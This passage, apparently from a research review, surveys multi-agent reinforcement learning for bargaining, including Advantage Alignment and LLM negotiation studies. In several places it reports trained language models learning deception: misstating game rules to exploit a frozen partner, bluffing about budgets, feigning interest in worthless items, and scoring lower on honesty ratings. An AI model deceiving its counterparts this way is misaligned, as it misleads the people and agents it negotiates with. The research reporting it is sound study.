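- β sets the strength of the whole extra term.

The sign of the extra term depends on the signs of the history and of Y_t. In an example with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent's advantage in the one earlier round was either +2 or −2. The agent now either concedes some items, which loses it 1 point and gives its partner 3, or takes those items back, which gains it 1 point and loses its partner 3. The extra term has magnitude 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 4.86 in all four cases.

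| History | Current move | Own advantage | Extra term | Modified advantage | Effect on the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (+2) | Concede | −1 | +4.86 | +3.86 | More likely |
| Good (+2) | Take | +1 | −4.86 | −3.86 | Less likely |
| Bad (−2) | Concede | −1 | −4.86 | −5.86 | Less likely |
| Bad (−2) | Take | +1 | +4.86 | +5.86 | More likely |

Duque and colleagues call these cases, in order, cooperative, empathetic, vengeful and spiteful. A naive learner would make concessions less likely in both rows where they appear.

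The formula includes the history because an agent can reward its partner's move only after the partner has made it. If B's request in round 3 helped A, A benefits if B learns to make such requests more often. A can encourage this only by treating B well from round 4 onwards, so that the request leads to more reward for B. If the request hurt A, A can likewise punish B by treating it badly in later rounds.

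A prosocial agent gives its partner's points the same weight as its own in every round, whereas the agent in the table weights its partner's advantage by +1.62 after a good round and −1.62 after a bad one. This agent still pursues its own reward, and its partner's advantage matters only because it affects what the partner will do later. The argument therefore assumes that the partner is trying to maximise its own return, and a partner that never changes its behaviour can't be shaped.

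Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain assumptions. They also prove that the extra term is zero when the agents are already in a Nash equilibrium. They present this as a strength because the method won't disturb a stable outcome, but the term is also zero at bad equilibria. If two agents are greedy in every round, the extra term doesn't push them to stop, so the method has to steer learning away from mutual greed before the agents settle there. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes how to extend the method to larger groups by replacing Y_t with the sum of all the other agents' advantages.

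### A negotiation game without words

To test the method on bargaining, Duque and colleagues changed Cao and colleagues' game in several ways.

| | Original game | Repeated version |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Private | Public |
| Requests | In turn, whole numbers | At the same time, any amount from 0 to 5 |
| Acceptance | Needed for a deal | None |
| If the requests clash | No deal on an invalid request | The agents share the items |
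| Memory | Partner's latest move | Earlier rounds with the same partner |
| Messages | Optional strings of symbols | None |

They made the values public because Advantage Alignment uses the partner's advantages in training, which would have given it an unfair edge over ordinary learners if the values had been private. An agent that asks for p of an item it values at v, while its partner asks for p′, earns

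r = p × v / max(5, p + p′).

If the two requests add up to 5 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise they share the items in proportion to their requests. Each item type is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other.

If both agents ask for 5, each gets half. The one that values the items more earns 2.5 and the other earns 0.5, for a total of 3. If the agent that values them less asks for nothing instead, the total is 5, so two greedy agents achieve a joint reward share of only 0.60. But asking for more gets an agent a larger share whatever its partner asks for. In a single round, each agent therefore does best by asking for everything, as in the original game, which hid the offers.

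These changes leave the agents with almost nothing to communicate, so the game tests whether selfish agents can learn to reciprocate but not whether they would learn to talk. The agents already know each other's values and neither can refuse a deal, so they have no values to report and no offers to explain. An agent can convey only its attitude, through the requests it made in earlier rounds.

Each type of agent played every other type in a league, with ten training runs of each. Naive, selfish agents trained with PPO, a standard method, learned to ask for a lot of everything and earned little against each other. PPO agents trained on the summed reward did well together but never learned to retaliate, and the selfish agents exploited them. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other, and an agent that always asked for 5 couldn't exploit them. In a sample game, two Advantage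 Alignment agents began greedily and became more cooperative from round to round.

One reported result does not match the stated reward rule and item values. A scripted cooperator, which asked for 5 of the items it valued more and 1 of the others, averaged 0.25, while the always-greedy agent averaged 0.30. The greedy agent therefore earned 20 per cent more than the cooperator, but the stated rule and values would give it 75 per cent more.

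Training was also unstable, so Duque and colleagues used the saved version of each agent that had earned the best return, rather than the last one. The league therefore shows what the method can find, but not whether the agents would keep cooperating if they continued to learn.

### Ten coins and a private hand

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) reintroduced private information and messages in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained language models on three repeated games: the prisoner's dilemma, a text version of Duque and colleagues' negotiation called Split No-Comm, and a new game called Trust-and-Split.

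In each round of Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins.

1. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other.
2. The agents each send one message in English. They can say anything.
3. Both then request a number of coins at the same time, and the same sharing rule as before settles clashes.
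4. The game reveals both hands and both requests before the next round.

An agent with rock can't tell whether its partner has paper or scissors, so it needs the messages to know who should get the coins. The messages aren't quite cheap talk, because the last step exposes any lie about a hand, and an agent that lies in one round can suffer for it in the next.

If both agents ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to the winner of the hand and 5 to the loser. Each agent wins half the time, so each averages 27.5 points. If the loser asks for nothing, the winner gets 100 points and each agent averages 50.

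Reciprocity should be easy to sustain here. An agent with the losing hand can gain 5 points by claiming everything, but if its partner then claims everything in the next round, the agent's expected score in that round drops from 50 to 25. Claiming everything therefore benefits the agent only if it values next round's points at less than a fifth of this round's, compared with two thirds in the prisoner's dilemma. Every game had ten rounds, and a known last round could in principle undermine cooperation because the partner has no later round in which to punish greed. But Piche and colleagues found no difference when they varied the number of rounds at random.

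With ordinary training, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up at the greedy payoff in all three games, even though they started with whatever cooperative habits they had picked up from human text. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models improved for a while before their scores collapsed.

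In Trust-and-Split, these agents told each other their hands honestly and then asked for all ten coins. Because they asked for all ten whatever they heard, their honesty had no effect. Training therefore gave the models no incentive to change their habit of answering truthfully, just as it had given Cao and colleagues' selfish agents no incentive to develop a language.

### Who can exploit whom

Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, using eight random seeds, and paired it with greedy and cooperative agents. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents came from ordinary training, and the cooperative agents came from training on the summed reward. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative agents were simple scripts. The table gives average points per round, with the first agent's score before the slash.

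| First agent | Second agent | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 / 27.5 | 82.5 / 82.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 / 49.9 | 127.5 / 127.5 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 / 50.6 | 68.3 / 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 / 41.6 | 109.8 / 109.8 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 / 30.0 | 82.0 / 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 / 37.1 | 134.0 / 102.7 |

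Split No-Comm has ten hats, ten books and ten balls, and each agent values each type at 1 or 10 per item. The values are public, at least one type is worth more to one agent than to the other, and the whole pool is worth the same to both. Across the possible values, two greedy agents would average 82.5 each and two perfect cooperators 127.5 each. The trained agents reached 86 per cent of that maximum.

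The cooperators in Trust-and-Split did even worse against greedy agents than would be expected from the sharing rule alone. If they had asked for all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one, they would have averaged 25. Instead they averaged 17.5, and the greedy agents averaged 50.6. This implies that the cooperators got about 3.4 coins with a winning hand instead of 5, so they must have asked for only about half of the coins. It isn't clear from the averages whether the greedy agents' messages misled them or an unfamiliar partner confused them.

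Against greedy partners, Advantage Alignment agents lost only 1.3 points in one game and 0.5 in the other compared with being greedy themselves. They start by cooperating, lose a little, and then retaliate. In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent answered a greedy request with one of its own and went back to cooperating after its partner did.

If two companies each picked a bargaining agent from those that Li and colleagues tested, a company could gain by switching from a cooperative agent to a competitive one. In these results, if both companies choose Advantage Alignment, neither gains by switching alone. In Trust-and-Split, each gets 41.6 points, and a company that switched would get 30.0 with the greedy agent or 37.1 with the unconditional cooperator. Neither gains by switching in Split No-Comm either. But if both start with the greedy agent, neither gains by switching alone, so that bad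 outcome is stable too.

Advantage Alignment agents still exploit a partner that always cooperates. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134.0 against such a partner, more than the 127.5 they could have earned by cooperating fully, and left the partner with 102.7. The method includes nothing to stop an agent from exploiting a partner that never retaliates.

Piche and colleagues also gave an untrained model detailed instructions to play tit-for-tat, including what counted as cooperating and defecting in each game. The model roughly followed these instructions in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't achieve robust cooperation in either splitting game.

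### Lying to a partner that listens

The greedy agents were honest with each other, but an agent trained the same way against a different partner learned to lie. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its partner, and the gap in their scores kept growing.

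The learner sometimes misstated the rules. When it had scissors and its partner had rock, for example, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a transcript, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not consider whether its partner was deceiving it. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also with low reasoning effort, had the same result after about 150 steps.

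The results differ because of the listener. GPT-OSS-120B's requests were affected by the messages it received, so a false message could earn the sender points. The model was also frozen, so it couldn't learn to ignore false messages. Both target models were small or limited in how much they could reason, and stronger models have appeared since. The result is therefore better evidence about what training rewards than about how easily current models can be fooled.

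A new learner trained only to maximize its own reward ended up cooperating with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. This is a harder test than the games against greedy agents, because the learner had all of its training to find a weakness in its partner. A different training method might still find one.

### Two runs in eight

Trust-and-Split usually works very well but sometimes fails completely. Its average score was 41.6, but two of the eight runs settled on greedy play, at about 27.5 points, so the other six must have averaged about 46.3, or 93 per cent of the maximum. A mixture like this would have a standard deviation of a little over 8, close to the reported 8.5. Two runs of Split No-Comm also stayed at the greedy score.

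Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training. The models' language then drifted, and they stopped following the required format. This looks more like a problem with training language models than with the idea of reciprocity, but anyone deploying such an agent would have to check which problem they had.

Advantage Alignment also needed two other parts of the training. One is a group baseline, which compares games with the same random events, such as the same sequence of hands, so that an agent's decisions don't get credit for a lucky hand. The other is a buffer of earlier versions of the agent, which serve as partners in half of the games. Piche and colleagues removed each part in turn, with three runs per setting.

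| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the alignment term matters in all three games. Removing the buffer ruins the results in Split No-Comm but makes no difference in Trust-and-Split. Removing the group baseline ruins the results in Trust-and-Split but makes no difference in Split No-Comm. Each result comes from three runs, and one run in four is liable to fail, so differences of a few points mean little, but the collapses are too large to dismiss.

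The strength β also needs tuning. Agents become greedy if it is too low, and if it is too high, they can raise the alignment term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. In a game where seven agents harvest apples, Duque and colleagues found that the highest β they tried gave the best collective result but also left the agents open to exploitation.

The method may not transfer easily to other models. Piche and colleagues applied the settings they had used for Qwen to Olmo3 7B, a model from another family. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed output. Piche and colleagues didn't tune the settings for Olmo3, so it isn't clear how much the method or the settings contributed to the failure.

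### Learning without the partner's rewards

Advantage Alignment also needs the partner's advantages during training. A developer that trains both agents has them, but two companies training rival negotiators would not. Cao and colleagues' agents never saw each other's utilities, so they couldn't have used the method without changes to it. Once trained, an agent needs only what it can observe in the game.

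Two papers from 2026 achieve cooperation without this access, though neither tests bargaining. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) get selfish agents to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma using ordinary reinforcement learning and a varied set of partners. Each agent plays half of its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. It isn't told which partner it has, so it learns to infer this during the game and adapt.

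That ability makes the agent open to influence. When Weis and colleagues froze such an agent and trained a second agent against it, the second agent learned to extort it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. Shaping is therefore a form of pressure that leads to a fair result only when both sides can apply it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies a different shaping method to language models, and Piche and colleagues describe its agents as steering opponents into equilibria that the agents can exploit.

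The agents went back to defecting if they knew from the start which partner they faced, because they no longer needed to adapt during the game and their partner lost the chance to influence them. They also defected if they trained only against another learner. Identifying partners had a different effect in Cao and colleagues' community of ten agents, where name tags helped a selfish agent take more from prosocial partners.

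In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) have an agent estimate its partner's interests from the reward it would itself expect if the two had swapped moves. The agent adds this estimate to its own expected reward. It also learns a hostile policy that subtracts the estimate, and switches to that policy for a fixed time when its partner's moves have reduced its reward too much.

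Both parts are necessary. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 points each, the cooperative policy alone earned 0.7 per round against a PPO learner, which earned 3.7. With the switch, the two agents together earned 5.99 of a possible 6, even when both were still learning. Switching gave no advantage in a game where one agent has to clean a river so that apples can grow for both. Coordination was the main difficulty in that game, and the purely cooperative policy produced a slightly higher total.

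Swapping places works in these games because both agents want the same kinds of thing, but it would fail in the item game. In the pepper game, the whole pool is worth 76 points at A's values, so both shares, measured at A's values, add up to 76 however the agents divide the items. If A gave the two shares equal weight, it would be indifferent between all divisions, and if it gave B's share less weight, it would still want everything. To find trades that benefit both, A has to know that B cares less about cherries than A does, which it can learn only from B's offers or messages.

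## What changes when the agents bargain in human language?

Agents that bargain in English don't have to invent a code. If B says that cherries are worth little to it, A can understand the sentence in their first game. But the sentence is still cheap talk, so B can say it and then ask for every cherry. The remaining difficulty is to use messages truthfully and, in a longer conversation, to keep track of what each side said and act on it.

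### Learning from human dialogues

Lewis and colleagues studied bargaining in English in 2017, a year before Cao and colleagues published their experiments with symbols. They collected 5,808 typed negotiations over books, hats and balls and trained a network to imitate the people in them. The network wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning, using the points it won as the reward.

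Only one agent learned during this second stage. Its partner was a frozen copy of the imitation network, because the agents' language drifted away from English when both learned. The reward depends on the deal, not on whether a person could follow the conversation, so two agents that adapt to each other can change what their words mean. Even with a frozen partner, the learner went back to imitating human dialogues after every four steps of reinforcement learning.

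The strongest version also planned ahead by generating ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the highest average score. Against the imitation network, it averaged 8.3 points out of 10 and reached a deal 94 per cent of the time. Against people, it averaged 4.6 points and reached a deal 57 per cent of the time, while the imitation network reached a deal with people 77 per cent of the time. The planning version tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The imitation network usually accepted the demand, but many people preferred to leave with nothing.

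Lewis and colleagues also found many cases in which an agent pretended to want something that was worth nothing to it. In one dialogue, the pool held four books, two hats and a ball, and the agent valued only the hats, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball. When its human partner refused, it asked for just the hats, as though giving up the books were a concession. The agent scored 10 and the person 6, the highest combined score possible.

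The paper describes this as deception that the agents learned without anyone designing it. The dialogue fits that description, but it also fits a simpler habit of opening with a large demand and then giving up the items worth nothing to the agent. That habit requires no idea of what the partner believes.

### Shared supplies and private projects

Current language models arrive with fluent English, so researchers can test how they bargain without training them for it. Yao, Zou and Hawkins did this in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, using a game in which two models share a supply of resources. Each model has three private projects and earns points by obtaining the right mix of resources for them. A game has four rounds, and each round works like this:

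1. The models exchange up to five messages each.
2. Both submit requests at the same time, within a budget and for at most two types of resource.
3. If the requests together exceed the supply of any resource, both models score nothing. Otherwise, each gets what it asked for.
4. Each model sees what the other bought, but not how many points it earned.

One of their scenarios has ten units of wood, ten of stone and six of gold.

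| Agent | Project needs | Points per run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 wood, 1 stone | 9 |
| A | 6 stone | 3 |
| A | 5 gold | 1 |
| B | 1 wood, 5 stone | 9 |
| B | 4 wood, 1 gold | 7 |
| B | 6 wood, 3 stone | 4 |

Either agent could earn 18 points by running its best project twice if it had the whole supply. But two runs of A's best project use all the wood, and two runs of B's use all the stone. The most they can earn together is 19 points, which they can reach if A runs its 9-point and 3-point projects and B runs its 7-point one. If each runs its best project once, they earn 9 points each, for a total of 18.

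Yao and colleagues measure conflict by dividing the best joint total by the sum of each agent's best possible total. Here that ratio is 19/36, or 0.53. They used scenarios with ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1. When the ratio is 1, both agents can get their best result at once.

In 720 games, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each bargained with a copy of themselves and with the other two models. A smaller, separate set of silent games paired only copies of the same model. The table compares these same-model pairs with and without talk. Joint efficiency is the points a pair earned as a percentage of the highest total the pair could have earned.

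| Ratio | Joint efficiency, silent | Joint efficiency, talking | Rounds within supply, silent | Rounds within supply, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong conflict) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1 (compatible goals) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talk helped a great deal, mainly by preventing requests that together exceeded the supply. Rounds that exceed the supply score zero, so dividing efficiency by the proportion of rounds within supply gives the average efficiency of the rounds that worked. Without talk, these rounds were already fairly efficient, averaging 83 per cent under strong conflict and 92 per cent with compatible goals. Talk raised those averages to 91 and 96 per cent.

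### Missing a solution that each could find alone

Before the games, Yao and colleagues gave each model full information about both agents' projects and kept only the scenarios that every model solved at the first attempt. Even so, pairs that talked reached the best joint total in only 33 per cent of rounds when their goals conflicted strongly and 70 per cent when their goals were compatible.

The first of these figures is hard to interpret because each model was prompted to maximise its own reward. In the wood and stone scenario, a selfish B should prefer 9 points to 7, even though the division that gives it 9 has the smaller total. Agents that settle for 18 points may therefore have understood each other perfectly. The result for compatible goals is much better evidence of a failure to coordinate. Pairs missed the best total in three rounds out of ten, even though neither agent had to give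 anything up to reach it.

Yao and colleagues describe four ways pairs went wrong, one of which was a lack of shared history. When they erased one agent's memory after every round, Qwen reached the best total 7.7 percentage points less often, and GPT-5 mini 6.3 points less often. Sonnet did slightly better with a partner that had no memory, perhaps because it used more of its available messages and so explained itself again each time.

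Pairs also held on to early proposals. In 339 rounds, the requests fitted within the supply but left room for improvement, and in 29 per cent of these the models had repeated their previous requests. This happened more often when both agents kept their memories (41 per cent) than when one forgot (16 per cent). So although remembering past rounds helps pairs avoid clashes, it can also keep them at a mediocre division.

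Equal splits caused some of the losses. In one of every eight rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource, and almost half of these rounds fell short of the best possible total. An equal split is easy to agree on, but it can lower the total because the agents' projects need different things.

In the last kind of failure, agents agreed on quantities and then requested different ones. A language model that labelled the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 42 per cent of the rounds in which requests exceeded the supply. In some cases, an agent worked out a new request from scratch in its private notes, without mentioning the split it had proposed. In others, an agent noticed a more profitable option after its partner had accepted. Yao and colleagues call this a failure of referential binding, meaning that the agent doesn't connect the words of the agreement to its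 later request. That explanation fits the forgotten proposals, but an agent that switches to a more profitable request may just be breaking a promise. The authors leave distinguishing the two for later work.

To find out how much private information mattered, they showed Qwen and GPT-5 mini each other's projects before the conversation. Over 120 games, efficiency rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent, and equal splits that missed the best total fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds. But the pairs reached the best total no more often than before (50.0 per cent, compared with 52.9). The pairs also abandoned agreements almost as often and repeated mediocre requests twice as often. Cao and colleagues' prosocial agents needed only B's utilities to divide the pool almost perfectly, whereas knowing each other's projects solved only part of the problem for Qwen and GPT-5 mini.

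### Partners from different companies

Agents that invent their own codes do badly with agents they haven't trained with. When their interests conflicted strongly, the language models did better with a different model than with a copy of themselves. Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together reached 79.8 per cent efficiency, compared with 63.7 for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2 for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Sharing English removes the translation problem, but it doesn't explain why the mixed pair did better than the matched pairs.

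The mixed pair did better because it clashed less often, exceeding the supply in 10.6 per cent of rounds, compared with 30.0 and 22.7 per cent for the two pairs of copies. It reached the best total in 34.4 per cent of rounds, between the rates for the pairs of copies. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict. Two copies may be more likely to insist on the same resource or back down at the same time, though nobody has tested this.

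When the agents' goals were compatible, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-5 mini reached 94.0 per cent efficiency when paired with a copy of itself, but 87.4 per cent when paired with Qwen, a weaker model.

### Why a single price leaves less to gain

Much of the recent work on training language models to bargain uses a simpler task, in which a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one product. Suppose the buyer will pay up to $2.00 for a bag of rice and the seller will accept $1.00 or more. At a price of $1.20, the buyer gains 80 cents and the seller gains 20. At $1.80, the buyer gains 20 cents and the seller gains 80. Their combined gain is $1.00 at every price between the two limits.

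When two agents haggle over one price, every deal is Pareto efficient, and their joint reward share is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. They can raise the total only by agreeing more often, and once they nearly always agree, anything one side gains comes from the other. Agents that divide several items can also raise the total by finding better trades. In the pepper game, for example, moving one cherry from B to A adds 4 points to the total, because A values it at 7 and B at 3.

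### Knowing less and getting more

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied this task with five language models, each bargaining with a copy of itself over ten cheap products such as rice and soap. In every round, both sides send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they have no deal after six rounds, both get nothing.

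The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit: both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. An uninformed agent knew only the range the limit came from. When only one agent knew the other's limit, the uninformed agent got the larger share in all five models. Standard bargaining theory predicts the opposite, because an agent that knows its partner's limit can offer just enough to make a deal worthwhile for the partner and keep most of the gain.

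A rough calculation shows how this could happen. In the rice scenario, the seller's limit lies between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose each limit is in the middle of its range, at $1.65 for the seller and $2.55 for the buyer, and each side opens with the best price it can't rule out before they meet halfway.

| Who knows the other's limit | Buyer opens at | Seller opens at | Halfway | Buyer's share, calculated | Buyer's share, observed |
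|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1.65 | $2.55 | $2.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Seller only | $1.20 | $2.55 | $1.88 | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.70 |
| Buyer only | $1.65 | $3.00 | $2.33 | 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Neither | $1.20 | $3.00 | $2.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.53 |

The uninformed buyer can open at $1.20 because it doesn't know the seller would lose money at that price. The informed seller knows the buyer can't pay more than $2.55, so it asks for no more than that. Meeting halfway then favours whichever side made the more extreme opening offer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the informed side concedes towards its partner's opening offer. A seller that used its knowledge as theory recommends would stay near $2.55 and wait for the buyer to raise its offer.

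Honesty does not explain why the informed agents got the smaller share, because they regularly misled their partners. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five bargainers, rated their honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, and the averages ran from 1.0 to 1.3. A score of 1 means that an agent misled its partner without technically lying, and 2 means that it withheld information without misleading anyone.

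Lying can help an agent in a single game. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller played by Claude Opus 4.7 could have accepted as little as $1.32. It told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30, and they settled at that price, which gave the seller 74 per cent of the gain. On average, though, Opus sellers in this condition did slightly worse than the buyers.

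### What training for profit did

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain. Its reward was its share of the gain, or zero without a deal. They used GRPO, a method that plays the same negotiation several times and reinforces the attempts that earned more than the rest, and CISPO, a variant that limits large updates differently. In the runs shown here, they trained one side against a frozen, untrained partner that did not know its limit. The price and profit changes are fractions of the available gain.

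| Trained side | Method | Price shift in its favour | Change in its profit | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | 0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller moved the price furthest but gained the least, because its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller. Each lost deal wastes the whole gain from that trade. The CISPO seller's average price was also slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer would have been better off refusing.

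In another experiment, a single model learned both roles by playing against itself. Training moved prices in the seller's favour in most conditions rather than to an even split, and the two sides closed fewer deals than untrained copies did. With CISPO, the total gain fell by 0.07 when only the buyer knew the other's limit and by 0.08 when neither side did. The largest loss, 0.14, occurred when the trained model sold to an untrained buyer. When both sides were trained and neither knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and by 0.43 with CISPO.

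Part of this fall in honesty may come from tougher prices rather than different wording. In a negotiation over salt, where the buyer's limit was $6.17, the untrained seller said it was happy to offer a fair price and asked for $5.50. GPT-5.2 gave it an honesty score of 2. In the same scenario, the trained seller said it wanted a fair price that would benefit both sides, asked for $7.00 and scored 0. Calling $7.00 fair is arguably misleading, but the two sellers' wording is almost the same. Rating the messages with the prices removed would show how much of the fall comes from wording.

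### More value or a larger share?

Three other studies from 2026 also trained language models to bargain for their own side. All three kept the partner frozen.

| Study | Subject of the bargaining | What the reward includes | Who learns | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | One price | Own share of the gain | One side, or one model in both roles | A larger share, with fewer deals for trained sellers |
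| Liu, Chen and colleagues | One price | Own share of the gain, with penalties for breaking the budget | Buyer | A larger share and more deals |
| Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues | One price | Own share, correct format and consistent offers | One side | Almost no overall gain |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | 7 to 10 contract terms | Value of the contract to itself, with a penalty for no deal | Seller | Partly a larger share, partly new value |

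In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen buyer against an untrained copy acting as the seller. The buyer's share of the gain in completed deals rose from 0.24 to 0.84, and its deal rate rose from 73 to 92 per cent. If failed negotiations count as zero, its average share rose from about 0.18 to 0.77. The extra deals can account for 0.19 of that increase of roughly 0.60, and the other 0.41 came out of the seller's share.

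Training also helped against a stronger seller, GPT-5.4, raising the buyer's deal rate from 60.5 to 75 per cent. The trained buyer earned a reward of 0.41, more than twice the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller. But GPT-5.4 reached a deal 91 per cent of the time, so the trained buyer missed more of the trades that would have benefited both sides.

The trained buyer also learned to bluff. In one negotiation it had a budget of $56. It opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, adding "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The untrained model opened at $50 and paid its full budget for the same product.

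Liu and colleagues attribute the later part of this learning to persuasion. Early in training, the buyer's opening offers fell so low that sellers walked away. The buyer then raised its opening offers for a while before lowering them again. This time, the deal rate stayed near 90 per cent and conversations grew longer. Better arguments could explain this pattern, but so could better-timed price concessions. Sending the seller the same prices with neutral messages would distinguish between the two explanations.

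In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues first trained Qwen models to imitate negotiations by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The two stages worked against each other. Imitation taught the models to hold out for better prices, which usually meant fewer deals. The 14-billion-parameter seller's deal rate fell from 97 to 49 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 99 per cent, but the seller's share in completed deals returned to 40 per cent, almost exactly where it had started.

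Bergemann and colleagues argue that the model learns to close deals because walking away earns no reward for the outcome, while a deal may earn some. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also gave no reward for a failed negotiation, and their buyer became far more demanding. One difference is that format and consistency made up as much as 1.5 of the 2.5 points available in Bergemann and colleagues' reward. Another is the starting point, since a seller that completes only half of its possible deals can gain a lot by agreeing more often.

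The rewards also score bad deals differently. Liu and colleagues' buyer lost a point for offering more than its budget, and the share of negotiations with such offers fell from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues' reward gave both a loss-making deal and a sensible refusal zero for the outcome. When no price could benefit both sides, their smaller seller made a deal with GPT-4.1 in 4 per cent of negotiations after reinforcement learning, up from 0.5 per cent after imitation.

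*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) is the study closest to the item game. Its sellers negotiated contracts with 7 to 10 terms. On some terms, such as price, the two sides had directly opposed interests. On others, each side had its own preferred option, but the term mattered more to one side than to the other, so a side could concede a term it cared less about in return for one it cared more about. Each side's values were private, and the seller's reward was the final contract's value to the seller.

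Four Gemma 4 models were each trained twice, once with a standard learning rate (which sets the size of each training update) and once with a rate three times as high. The two larger models, shown in the table, gained about the same amount for themselves at either rate. Values in the table run from 0 for a side's worst possible contract to 1 for its best.

| Model | Learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Change in the sum |
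|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | Standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31B | Standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12B | Tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31B | Tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the standard learning rate, the buyer lost about nine tenths of what the seller gained, and the change in their sum was too small to distinguish from zero, so the selfish reward mostly redistributed value. With the same reward at the tripled rate, the buyer lost only about half of what the seller gained, so roughly half of the gain was new value. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once and chose this breakdown after seeing the results, so the effect of the learning rate is uncertain. A joint gain was possible only because the contract had several terms. If a completed deal set only a price, the change in the sum, shown in the last column, would always be zero.

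Even with many terms, 75 to 81 per cent of the larger sellers' improvement came from the terms on which the two sides were directly opposed. The sellers also learned to state their demands immediately. At the tripled rate, the 31B model named specific terms in its first message in nearly every negotiation, up from about a quarter before training.

Freezing the partner makes training more stable, but the partner never learns to resist. In Trust-and-Split, a model learned to lie to a frozen partner that kept believing it. Tabacof and Joglekar found a milder version of this risk when they trained their smallest seller at ten times the standard rate. They trained it against two OpenAI models and tested it against two other buyers, a newer OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. Its average score rose, but most of the gain came from negotiations with the newer OpenAI model. When the seller failed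 to reach a deal, it had kept making counter-offers without conceding anything.
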